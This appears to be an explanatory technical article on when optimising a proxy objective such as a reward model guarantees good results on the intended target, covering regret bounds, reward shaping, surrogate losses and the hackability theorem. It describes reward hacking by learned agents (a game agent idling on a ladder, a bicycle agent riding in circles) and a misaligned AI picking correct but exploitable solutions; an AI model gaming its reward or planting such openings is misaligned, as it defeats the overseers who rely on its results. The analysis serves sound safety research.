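# Verifying that optimised proxy objectives stay close to the intended target

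## What does it mean to verify an optimised proxy?

A proxy objective is a quantity that people can calculate and try to maximise in place of something they care about but cannot calculate. Schools work on test scores because nobody can directly measure how educated a child is, and governments watch GDP because they cannot directly measure welfare. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth adds step counts (for health) and citation counts (for good research). All these numbers are connected to what people want, but trouble tends to start when somebody tries hard to raise them. Goodhart's law, which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

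In that saying, "target" means the number people chase, but from here on it means the quantity the designers want to be high, whether or not anyone can compute it. The proxy is the computable objective that stands in for the target. An optimiser is any procedure that searches a set of candidate solutions for one with a high score. Given a proxy, it returns a solution with a high proxy score. Verifying an optimised proxy means proving that such a solution is also acceptable by the standard of the target, ideally before anyone relies on it.

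### Reward models

In AI, a central example of a proxy is the reward model, a neural network that learns to score text roughly as a human judge would. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. When asked who the South African president was, in a case from the PRISM dataset, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second response. The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, assuming that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.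 A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers next optimise against the reward model. The crudest method, listed as rejection sampling in Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to generate many responses and keep those that score well. A more elaborate method is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself until its responses score highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The penalty is used because hard optimisation can exploit weaknesses in the reward model, an effect that experimenters have since measured in some detail.

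*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes mistakes in the human labels from mistakes the reward model makes when generalising from them. A reward model that imitated the annotators perfectly would still be a proxy if the annotators missed things.

The training data also determine only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor how far one response falls short of another. A raw score of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and judging from a reward model whether a response is good enough requires some outside standard.

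### A three-option example

Let $X$ be the set of solutions available to the optimiser, such as programs, designs or settings of a network's weights. The target $T$ and the proxy $P$ each assign a number to every solution. A specification is a yes-or-no condition that an acceptable solution must meet. The simplest kind sets a minimum value for the target, such as $T(x)\ge 0.60$.

Optimisers seldom hit the exact maximum, so it makes sense to allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and to ask about all the solutions whose proxy score comes that close to the best possible score $P^*$. They form the near-optimal set:

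$$N_\varepsilon=\{x\in X : P(x)\ge P^*-\varepsilon\}.$$

Suppose there are only three options, and the specification is a target of at least 0.60.

| Option | Proxy | Target | Meets the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 0.90 | yes |
| b | 0.98 | 0.10 | no |
| c | 0.60 | 0.80 | yes |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the near-optimal set contains only a, which passes. Raising the tolerance to 0.02 adds b, which fails, and lowers the worst target value in the set from 0.90 to 0.10. Option c is a decent solution, but it enters the set only when the tolerance reaches 0.40, so a competent search on this proxy will not choose it.

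(This assumes that the optimiser has to return one option outright; if it may mix them at random, the worst case takes a short calculation.)

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who reports that optimising a proxy "works" could mean any of the following.

1. Some near-optimal solution meets the specification.
2. The solution that this optimiser returned meets the specification.
3. Every near-optimal solution meets the specification.

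At a tolerance of 0.02, the three claims give different results in the example. Some near-optimal solution passes, because a does, but not every one passes, because b fails. Whether the returned solution passes depends on which of the two the search returned. A larger tolerance can only add solutions to the near-optimal set, so it makes the "some" claim easier to satisfy and the "every" claim harder.

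In a bilevel optimisation problem, a leader makes a decision, a follower then optimises its own objective, and the leader's outcome depends on the follower's response. The problem is ambiguous when several responses are equally good for the follower. Researchers have long distinguished an optimistic version, in which the follower chooses the one that is best for the leader, from a pessimistic version, in which it chooses the worst. *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization* (Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne, 2019) goes further than the pessimistic version by requiring the leader's constraints to hold for every response whose objective value is within a set tolerance of the follower's optimum.

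Their worked example can be checked by hand. The leader picks a number $x\ge 0$ and wants it as small as possible. The follower then picks the largest $y$ it can, subject to $y\le 1+x/10$, and the leader needs $y\ge 1-x/10$. If the follower optimises exactly, the leader can choose $x=0$, because the follower then picks $y=1$, which just meets the requirement. If the follower can fall short of its optimum by up to 0.1, it may return any $y$ from 0.9 to 1 at $x=0$, and every value below 1 breaks the leader's constraint. Choosing $x=0$ is therefore safe only if the follower optimises exactly. To allow for the shortfall, the leader has to move to $x=0.5$, where the near-optimal values of $y$ run from 0.95 to 1.05 and the requirement is $y\ge 0.95$. This stronger guarantee makes the leader's own objective worse by 0.5.

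When a person or a program can check a solution against the specification, it makes sense to inspect whatever the optimiser returns, which takes less work than reasoning about solutions that never appeared. But designers often use a proxy precisely because they can't evaluate the target. Inspection also covers only the solution inspected, and if the team retrains with a different random seed, the search may return b instead.

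A proof about every near-optimal solution still holds after such changes, because it covers any optimiser whose output comes within the tolerance, however that optimiser works. This makes it the natural guarantee to ask for when nobody knows how the optimiser settles near-ties, which is usually the case. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, assume nothing about the path an optimiser takes, because researchers understand optimisation in deep reinforcement learning poorly and its results are often random and suboptimal. Neth suggests a worst-case analysis for the simpler situation in which several solutions tie exactly for the best proxy score, which means examining the one with the lowest target value. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020), in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems*, turn the same idea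 into a game in which an adversary picks the near-optimal solution that does the most damage. If that solution meets the specification, all the others do too.

The adversary could be a real AI system. AISI describes an "exploitable search problem", a term from Pfau and Irving, which arises when a task has many correct solutions and a misaligned AI system chooses among them. The system could keep selecting correct solutions that also do harm, for example by leaving openings for later exploits. Good average results over typical solutions would not rule out this harm.

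The obvious objection to the "every" claim is that it is too strong, since a solution that no real optimiser would find can make it false. Neth mentions the alternative of assigning probabilities to the different routes an optimiser might take. This works if the probabilities are accurate, but they depend on the particular optimiser, and somebody has to establish them. The "every" claim also doesn't cover solutions outside the near-optimal set. To use it, the designers must also show that the optimiser got within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible proxy score, which is typically unknown for a large neural network.

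### Pass or fail, and by how much

A specification returns a verdict. Regret returns an amount: the best achievable value of the target minus the value actually obtained,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(x)=\max_{x'\in X}T(x')-T(x).$$

In the three-option example, the regret is 0 for a, 0.10 for c and 0.80 for b. A quantitative guarantee bounds the regret of every near-optimal solution. With a tolerance of 0.01, that bound can be zero. With a tolerance of 0.02, the smallest valid bound is 0.80, which is so loose that it is almost useless.

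We can convert a guarantee of minimum target value into a guarantee of maximum regret, or the reverse, only if we know the best achievable target value. Here it is 0.90, so "target at least 0.60" and "regret at most 0.30" are the same condition. If the best achievable value were 0.50, a solution with zero regret would still fall short of the 0.60 target.

Regret also doesn't depend on the starting point, so it doesn't show whether optimising the proxy made things better or worse than before. Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, where neither can be negative and limited resources require $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The target is $x+y$, but only happiness is measurable, so the proxy is $x$. The best feasible state has both goods at about 3.32, worth 6.64 in total. Maximising the proxy gives happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, a regret of roughly 2.4. This is a loss of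 about 1.75 units of value if the starting point was three units of each good, but a gain of about 0.25 if it was two of each, and the regret is the same in both cases.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that any definition of reward hacking (optimisation that raises the proxy and leaves the target low) needs a threshold on the target. They set it at the target value the system achieved before optimisation began, and this gives one non-arbitrary way to set the floor in a specification. The standard is modest, because a solution can meet it and still be far from the best one available.

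### Testing and verifying

Testing and verification both compare a system with a specification, but differ in how many cases they cover. *Intent Formalization* (2026) distinguishes tests, which cover finitely many inputs, from proofs, which cover all possible inputs. Runtime checks fall in between because they apply to each execution in production but catch a violation only as it happens. Edsger Dijkstra argued decades ago in *Structured programming* that tests can reveal bugs but never show that there are none, because a program has too many possible inputs for sampling to establish correctness.

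The same distinction applies to neural networks. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), a specification is a list of properties, each of which pairs a set of inputs with a set of outputs. The network satisfies a property if every input in the first set produces an output in the second. An input that doesn't is a counterexample, and a single one shows that the network violates the property. Showing that the network satisfies the property takes a verification tool that is sound (its verdicts are never wrong) and complete (it always reaches one). *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) outlines one technique, in which engineers encode both the network and the desired property as a logical formula and a solver checks whether the formula holds for all inputs. A successful check proves only the property that the engineers wrote down,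 for the inputs they specified, so the paper's claim that the property then holds in all real-world situations is slightly overstated.

Such a proof covers every input to a single network. The claim about near-optimal solutions covers every input to every network that training might have returned with a proxy score within the tolerance. Testing isn't enough to establish this claim either, because ten training runs that all return option a don't prove that an eleventh won't return b.

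### When the solution is a policy

In reinforcement learning the solution is a policy: a rule $\pi$ that gives a probability for each action in each situation, or state. For a chatbot the prompt is the state and the response is the action, and the exchange may end there. A policy that drives cars has consequences that run on, since each action affects which states come next, and its score has to add up rewards over time. The occupancy measure keeps track of this. It is the discounted frequency with which the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

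$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to one. If $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that spends its first step in one state and all later steps in another gives the two states weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Skalse and colleagues omit the factor $1-\gamma$ and refer to visit counts, which changes only the scale.

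The expected return of a policy under a reward function $R$ is then a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

so it is linear in the occupancy measure. The proxy and the target use the same weights and differ only in the rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues have a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers; the target is low total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving the two go together. Optimisation changes the weights, and the new weights may fall on situations that ordinary driving hardly ever produces, where high speed and short commutes can come apart.

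A policy is near-optimal if its proxy return is at least the best possible proxy return minus $\varepsilon$. Because returns are linear in the occupancy measure, this condition is a linear inequality, and so is a lower bound on the target return. Every near-optimal policy meets the lower bound exactly when every occupancy measure that the environment allows and that satisfies the first inequality also satisfies the second.

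## When does a high proxy score guarantee a good result on the target?

The simplest guarantee applies when the proxy is close to the target at every available solution. If $|P(x)-T(x)|\le\delta$ for all $x$ in $X$, then every solution in the near-optimal set has regret at most $2\delta+\varepsilon$.

### A proxy that is accurate everywhere

To prove this, let $\hat{x}$ be any solution whose proxy score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and let $x^*$ be the solution with the highest target value. Then

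$$\begin{aligned}
T(\hat{x}) &\ge P(\hat{x})-\delta && \text{(the proxy overrates } \hat{x} \text{ by at most } \delta)\\
&\ge P^*-\varepsilon-\delta && (\hat{x} \text{ is near-optimal})\\
&\ge P(x^*)-\varepsilon-\delta && (P^* \text{ is the highest proxy score})\\
&\ge T(x^*)-2\delta-\varepsilon && \text{(the proxy underrates } x^* \text{ by at most } \delta).
\end{aligned}$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, regret is at most 0.12, and it can reach that limit. Suppose one option has a target value of 0.90 and a proxy score of 0.85, and another has a target value of 0.78 and a proxy score of 0.83. The optimiser may return the second option, which loses 0.12. A tighter bound therefore requires further assumptions.

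The error counts twice because the proxy can be too high for the solution returned and too low for the best one. Underrating matters only at $x^*$, so a proxy can badly underrate thousands of mediocre solutions without doing harm. Overrating any solution can matter, because nobody knows in advance which one the search will return. In the three-option example, the proxy overrates option b by 0.88, so the bound is at least 1.76, which is useless when the largest possible regret is 0.80.

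A constant error doesn't weaken the bound either, since we can subtract it before measuring $\delta$. In general, the gap between the largest and smallest values of $P(x)-T(x)$ can replace $2\delta$ in the bound.

Statisticians use the same argument when the proxy is the average loss on a training sample and the target is the average loss on the whole population. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) use it to bound the chosen model's excess loss over the best model in its class. The bound is twice the largest discrepancy between the two averages, and they warn that it can be too pessimistic. For any non-trivial class of models, the largest discrepancy shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples. If the class is small and its best member has zero loss, the excess loss should shrink like $(\log n)/n$. With a million examples, ignoring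 constants, the two rates give 0.001 and 0.000014.

A regret bound shows that a solution meets a specification only if every solution with regret within the bound meets it. If the specification is a target value of at least 0.60 and the regret bound is 0.12, the bound guarantees this only when the best achievable target value is at least 0.72. Specifications of this kind can be checked more directly with the first line of the proof, which shows that a returned solution with a proxy score of 0.70 has a target value of at least 0.65, regardless of how well the search performed.

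Other specifications may have little to do with the target. Suppose the target is the share of customer requests that an assistant resolves, and the specification is that it never reveals one customer's data to another. An assistant could come within 0.12 of the best resolution rate and still leak data, and a more accurate proxy for the resolution rate wouldn't help. The designers would have to build the requirement into the target or prove separately that the assistant meets it.

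### Small errors over many steps

For a policy, the natural assumption is about individual steps: the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most $\delta$ for every action in every state. We now measure the return as the total discounted reward, which is the weighted average $J$ from the previous section divided by $1-\gamma$. For any fixed policy, the error in this total is at most

$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

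This is one part of a standard result called the simulation lemma, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states in full. Putting $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $\delta$ in the earlier proof gives

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon.$$

If $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, regret is at most $2+\varepsilon$. The discount factor has multiplied the error by 100.

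Whether a loss of 2 is large depends on how the environment gives rewards. If a policy can earn up to 1 at every step, its discounted total can reach 100, and a loss of 2 is minor. But if the task gives a single reward of 1 on completion, no policy can earn more than 1, so every policy satisfies the bound. If a proxy for this task mistakenly gives 0.01 for every step the agent spends waiting, then waiting forever is worth $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$ and finishing the task at the next step is worth 0.99, so an optimal agent for this proxy never finishes.

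Errors in a simulator can have a much larger effect. The simulation lemma has a second term for errors in the simulator's next-state probabilities. If those probabilities are off by a total of 0.01 for each action and rewards are at most 1, this term is 49.5 at $\gamma=0.99$, about half of the largest possible return. It grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because a wrong transition can affect all the rewards that follow.

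### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that common methods of learning rewards tend to produce errors like the waiting agent's. They study proxies that reward an intermediate goal as though it were valuable in itself. They use the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted total, and their main example has three states.

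- In the common state the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability $p$ at each step.
- At the intermediate goal the reward is $-1$. The agent can stay there or move on.
- At the final goal the reward is a large number $M$. The agent then goes back to the common state.

When $p=0.01$ and $M=20$, the best policy is to always try to move on. An agent that does this spends about 98% of its time in the common state and receives an average true reward of 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct except at the intermediate goal, where it gives $+1$ instead of $-1$. Moving on then yields an average proxy reward of 0.21, whereas staying at the intermediate goal yields 1. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays, and its average true reward is $-1$, the lowest possible under any policy.

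Any proxy reward above about 0.20 at the intermediate goal, just 1% of the reward at the final goal, is enough to keep the agent there because it so rarely gets to visit the final goal. The proxy is wrong by 2 at one state, which is small only compared with $M$. The uniform bound therefore allows a regret of 4, and the actual regret of 1.19 is within that limit.

The general theorem covers proxies that mix reward with value. A state's value is the future reward it leads to, measured relative to the long-run average. Marklund and colleagues say a proxy conflates the two to degree $\beta$ if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals $(1-\beta)$ times the reward plus $\beta$ times the value. However small $\beta$ is, optimising the proxy in the three-state example gives an average of $-1$ if $M is large enough and $p$ is small enough. For $\beta=0.1$, their proof shows that $M>900$ and $p<1/30$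 suffice.

Reward learning can produce such a mixture because people choose with the future in mind. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. In the standard method, people compare short stretches of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only the rewards inside each stretch. If they also consider what each stretch leads to, the method attributes that future value to the states in the stretch. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited single-step comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with $p=0.01$, optimising this learned reward gives the worst possible result whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.01. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the method converges on the wrong function.

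Some evidence comes from video game experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, in which an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game and the proxy rewards. However, the theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings.

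### Extra rewards that preserve the ranking

Designers often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly. Reward shaping can go wrong in the way just described. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, describes an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

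Klassen's simplified version gives a reward of $-1$ per step and 100 at the goal. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward step brings the reward for a forward step to 2, while a backward step still gives $-1$. The agent can therefore earn 1 each time it steps forward and back, without limit. Subtracting 3 for each backward step fixes this. A backward step then gives $-4$, and the round trip gives $-2$, the same as without the bonus.

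Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0),$$

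provided the potentials are bounded and $\gamma<1$. Each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except that of the starting state. No policy controls where it starts, so the extra rewards change every policy's expected return by the same amount. The ranking of policies stays the same, and so do all the differences between them. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best shaped return therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the original reward. There is no $2\delta$ term, even though the potentials, and hence the error at individual steps, may be enormous.

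This also explains how rewarding progress can be safe in one form and disastrous in another. Marklund and colleagues show that using the value function as the reward can lead to the worst possible policy. But Klassen notes that the optimal value function is an excellent potential, because after shaping, the optimal value of every state is zero and learning becomes easy. With a potential, an agent that stays at an intermediate goal gets no continuing bonus, and if the potential there is positive, it loses a small amount, $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$, per step.

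The guarantee depends on the exact form of the bonus. If a designer leaves out the factor $\gamma$ and adds $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, the agent keeps an extra $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a potential of 1 at the intermediate goal, the agent earns 0.01 per step for waiting there, the same error that kept the earlier agent from finishing. If episodes end, every final state must also have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states. Otherwise the last potential doesn't cancel, and policies that end in different places receive different bonuses. The guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor guide to progress or changes during training.

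Several recent systems use language models to write or supply the extra rewards. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) puts a language model's estimate of progress into the potential form, so the theorem applies to it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) does something similar, and notes that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover Text2Reward and Eureka, two earlier systems in which a language model writes the reward code. The guarantee doesn't cover the rewards generated in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) either, because they omit the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation. An agent can't keep accumulating a bonus that it can collect only once, but such a bonus can still change which behaviour is best.

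Shaping preserves the original reward, including any mistakes in it, such as those from an unreliable success detector.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, any other change can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. In a known environment there is a little more freedom. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the result that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by shaping, positive scaling and changes that leave the expected reward of each action untouched. They remove these harmless differences and measure the distance $d$ that remains. If the proxy ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching to it loses at most

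$$U\cdot d\cdot\big(\text{best target return}-\text{worst target return}\big),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a small distance is necessary as well as sufficient for low worst-case regret.

Comparing reward values directly can't guarantee a good result on the target, because two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. EPIC, an earlier measure from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes only shaping and scaling. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, against 0.856 for a comparable STARC measure. Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, when the correct distance was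 0. The measure still put the test rewards in the expected order, but an estimate that inaccurate can't support a regret bound.

### Surrogate losses in classification

Classification has another kind of guarantee, for a proxy used because the target is too hard to optimise. A classifier assigns each input $x$ a score $f(x)$ and predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ otherwise. The target is a low error rate, but finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable for many classes of models. Training therefore minimises a smoother quantity, the surrogate loss, which depends on $\alpha=y f(x)$, the true label $y$ multiplied by the score. Examples are the hinge loss, $\max(1-\alpha,0)$, and the squared loss, $(1-\alpha)^2$.

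Let $R(f)$ be the error rate and $R_\phi(f)$ the average surrogate loss, with $R^*$ and $R_\phi^*$ the lowest values that any classifier at all could reach. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\le R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*,$$

where the function $\psi$ depends only on the choice of surrogate. Results of this type are called surrogate risk bounds, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) describes them as well studied for ordinary two-class problems. For the hinge loss $\psi(\theta)=\theta$, so an excess loss of 0.01 means an excess error rate of at most 0.01. For the squared loss $\psi(\theta)=\theta^2$. An excess loss of 0.01 then means an excess error rate of at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, or ten percentage points.

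The proof for squared loss starts with a single input. If the label is $+1$ with probability $\eta$, the best score is $2\eta-1$, and any other score $s$ adds $(s-(2\eta-1))^2$ to the expected loss. Predicting the less likely label adds $\theta=|2\eta-1|$ to the error rate. A score that predicts this label is either zero or opposite in sign to the best score, so it differs from the best score by at least $\theta$ and adds at least $\theta^2$ to the expected loss. Because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, averaging over inputs shows that the square of the overall increase in error rate is at most the overall increase in expected loss.

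The worst case is a problem full of near-ties, inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. Suppose every input has a 55% chance of the label $+1$, and a classifier scores every input at zero, which counts as predicting $-1$. Its excess loss is 0.01 and its excess error rate is 0.10, the most the bound allows. Bartlett and colleagues also show that the bound improves when near-ties are rare. If the likelier label always has a probability of at least 70%, the excess squared loss is at least 0.4 times the excess error rate, so an excess loss of 0.01 permits an excess error rate of at most 0.025.

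Some reasonable-looking surrogate losses do not guarantee a low error rate. Bartlett and colleagues call a surrogate classification-calibrated if restricting the score to the wrong side of zero always makes the lowest achievable loss strictly higher. A convex surrogate is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a negative slope and no kink at zero. One of their counterexamples equals $e^{-2\alpha}$ up to zero and $e^{-\alpha}$ above it. It is decreasing and strictly convex but has a kink at zero. For an input with a 40% chance of the label $+1$, the loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero. A score just above zero adds almost nothing to the loss but predicts the less likely label, which raises the error rate by 0.20.

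The bound compares a classifier with the best of all possible classifiers, but real training searches only a restricted class. The excess loss is the gap between the trained model and the best model in the class, plus the gap between that model and the best possible one. Better optimisation reduces only the first gap. If the second gap is 0.09 in squared loss, then even with perfect training the bound guarantees only that the excess error rate is at most 0.30.

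When the allowed scores are restricted, even a perfectly optimised proxy can do badly on the target. Suppose the inputs $-1$, $1$ and $20$ are equally common and have labels $-1$, $+1$ and $+1$. The only allowed scores are $x-b$, so training chooses the threshold $b$. Setting $b=0$ classifies every input correctly, but the squared loss penalises the score of 20 for being far above 1, and its minimum is at $b\approx 6.33$. The input $1$ then falls below the threshold, so a third of the cases are misclassified. The theorem still holds, but the excess loss is about 80, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

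### Why average accuracy isn't enough

All four guarantees control the error at every solution the optimiser could reach. The uniform bound does this directly, and its sequential version covers every action in every state. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the surrogate bound holds for every classifier.

Regret can be high even when the proxy's average error is small. In the three-state example, the best policy spends about 1% of its time at the intermediate goal, so the proxy's average error along that policy's path is only 0.02 per step. If we could use this figure as $\delta$, regret would be at most 0.04. The actual regret is 1.19, because the optimised policy spends all its time in the one state where the proxy is wrong.

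## Can any imperfect proxy be optimised without limit?

A proxy can misjudge the target and still be harmless, provided that raising the proxy never lowers the target. In their 2022 paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues asked when such proxies exist. Write $J_P(\pi)$ and $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under the proxy and under the target. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

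$$J_P(\pi)<J_P(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi'),$$

and unhackable if no pair does. An optimiser working on an unhackable proxy could take any route and stop anywhere, and no increase in the proxy return would reduce the target return.

### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

One example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. On the target, the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1 each. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. If it scores one choice above another, the gap is at least 1, and the kitchen can offset at most 1, so the higher-scoring choice is never worth less on the target. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth twice as much on the target.

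The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. This policy gets 0.5 on both the proxy and the target. Cleaning only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the target, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

A stationary policy is one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite environment, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stationary policies only if they rank those policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The only useful unhackable proxies are therefore the harmless variants from the previous section, such as a rescaled or shaped copy of the target.

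If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, every policy must have the same return on both after rescaling, because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. The argument is shortest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout. Some policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both, so each reward's returns can be rescaled to give these policies 1 and 0. If a third policy then got 0.6 on the proxy and 0.3 on the target, the agent could instead follow the best policy with probability 0.45 and the worst otherwise, which gives 0.45 on both. This mixture has a lower proxy return and a higher target return than the third policy, so the rewards would be hackable. Such a mixture exists whenever a policy's two rescaled returns differ.

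A stationary policy's actions can't depend on an earlier coin toss, so the full proof uses geometry. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point. The points with equal proxy return form a flat surface, as do those with equal target return. If a proxy surface and a target surface cross at a point, they divide the space around it into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy return is higher than at that point and the target return is lower. The proof needs only a small region with room to move in every direction, so it also applies within the near-optimal set for any $\varepsilon>0$.

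If the set of policies is finite, the harmful wedge may fall in a gap between them. Skalse and colleagues show that in this case every target has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. They gradually turn the target into its opposite and stop at the first change in the ranking, which must be a tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, requiring that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. With only two policies, which always lie on one line, a non-trivial proxy either agrees with a non-trivial target or reverses it. The exception for finite sets covers the deterministic policies of a finite environment, but it helps little with language models, because they sample their responses and training adjusts their probabilities by small amounts.

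### Why a misranked pair may not matter

Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so unsafe to optimise. The main objection is that a proxy counts as hackable if it and the target rank any two policies in opposite orders, but a guarantee about the optimised result depends only on the near-optimal policies. In the three-option example, the proxy ranks b above c (0.98 against 0.60) and the target ranks c above b (0.80 against 0.10), so the proxy is hackable. Yet option a is best on both, so regret is still zero at a tolerance of 0.01.

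Optimising an unhackable proxy doesn't guarantee a good result on the target either. In the cleaning example, the safe proxy gives the same score for cleaning all three rooms as for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, so a perfect optimiser may leave the kitchen dirty. A constant proxy, which scores every outcome the same, is unhackable with respect to every target, but optimising it guarantees nothing about the result.

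The theorem does apply within the near-optimal set if the optimiser can mix options at random, so the objection needs checking there too. All of these mixtures are within 0.01 of the best proxy score:

| Policy | Expected proxy | Expected target |
|---|---|---|
| always a | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 75% a, 25% b | 0.995 | 0.700 |
| 98% a, 2% c | 0.992 | 0.898 |
| 50% a, 50% b | 0.990 | 0.500 |

The second and third rows are a misranked pair, as the theorem requires. The guarantee depends on how much target value the worst mixture loses. Replacing a with b lowers the target value by 0.80 and the proxy score by 0.02, a ratio of 40, while for c the ratio is 0.25. With tolerance $\varepsilon$, worst-case regret is therefore $40\varepsilon$, up to a maximum of 0.80. A tolerance of at most 0.0075 guarantees an expected target value of at least 0.60, and regret vanishes as the tolerance goes to zero. The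 same calculation works in any finite environment where every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the target, although the ratio may be very large.

The theorem doesn't show that the optimum of an imperfect proxy is bad. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and accept that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They note that a behaviour with a low proxy score and a high target value is often no threat. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They also cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

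The strict definition is still useful when nobody can show that the optimiser got close to the best proxy score. A search that moves from c to b and stops has raised the proxy by 0.38 but lowered the target by 0.70. Real optimisers do stop short of the best score. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task in which better-tuned training found a cartwheeling motion. It exceeded earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator, so earlier agents were evidently far from the optimum.

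Laidlaw and colleagues consider unhackability "clearly too restrictive". Under their own definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must correlate with the target under the reference policy (the one from which optimisation starts), and only the proxy's optimal policy has to at least match the reference policy's target value. Misranking b and c doesn't matter by this standard, because a is at least as good as any starting point.

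### When the proxy leaves something out

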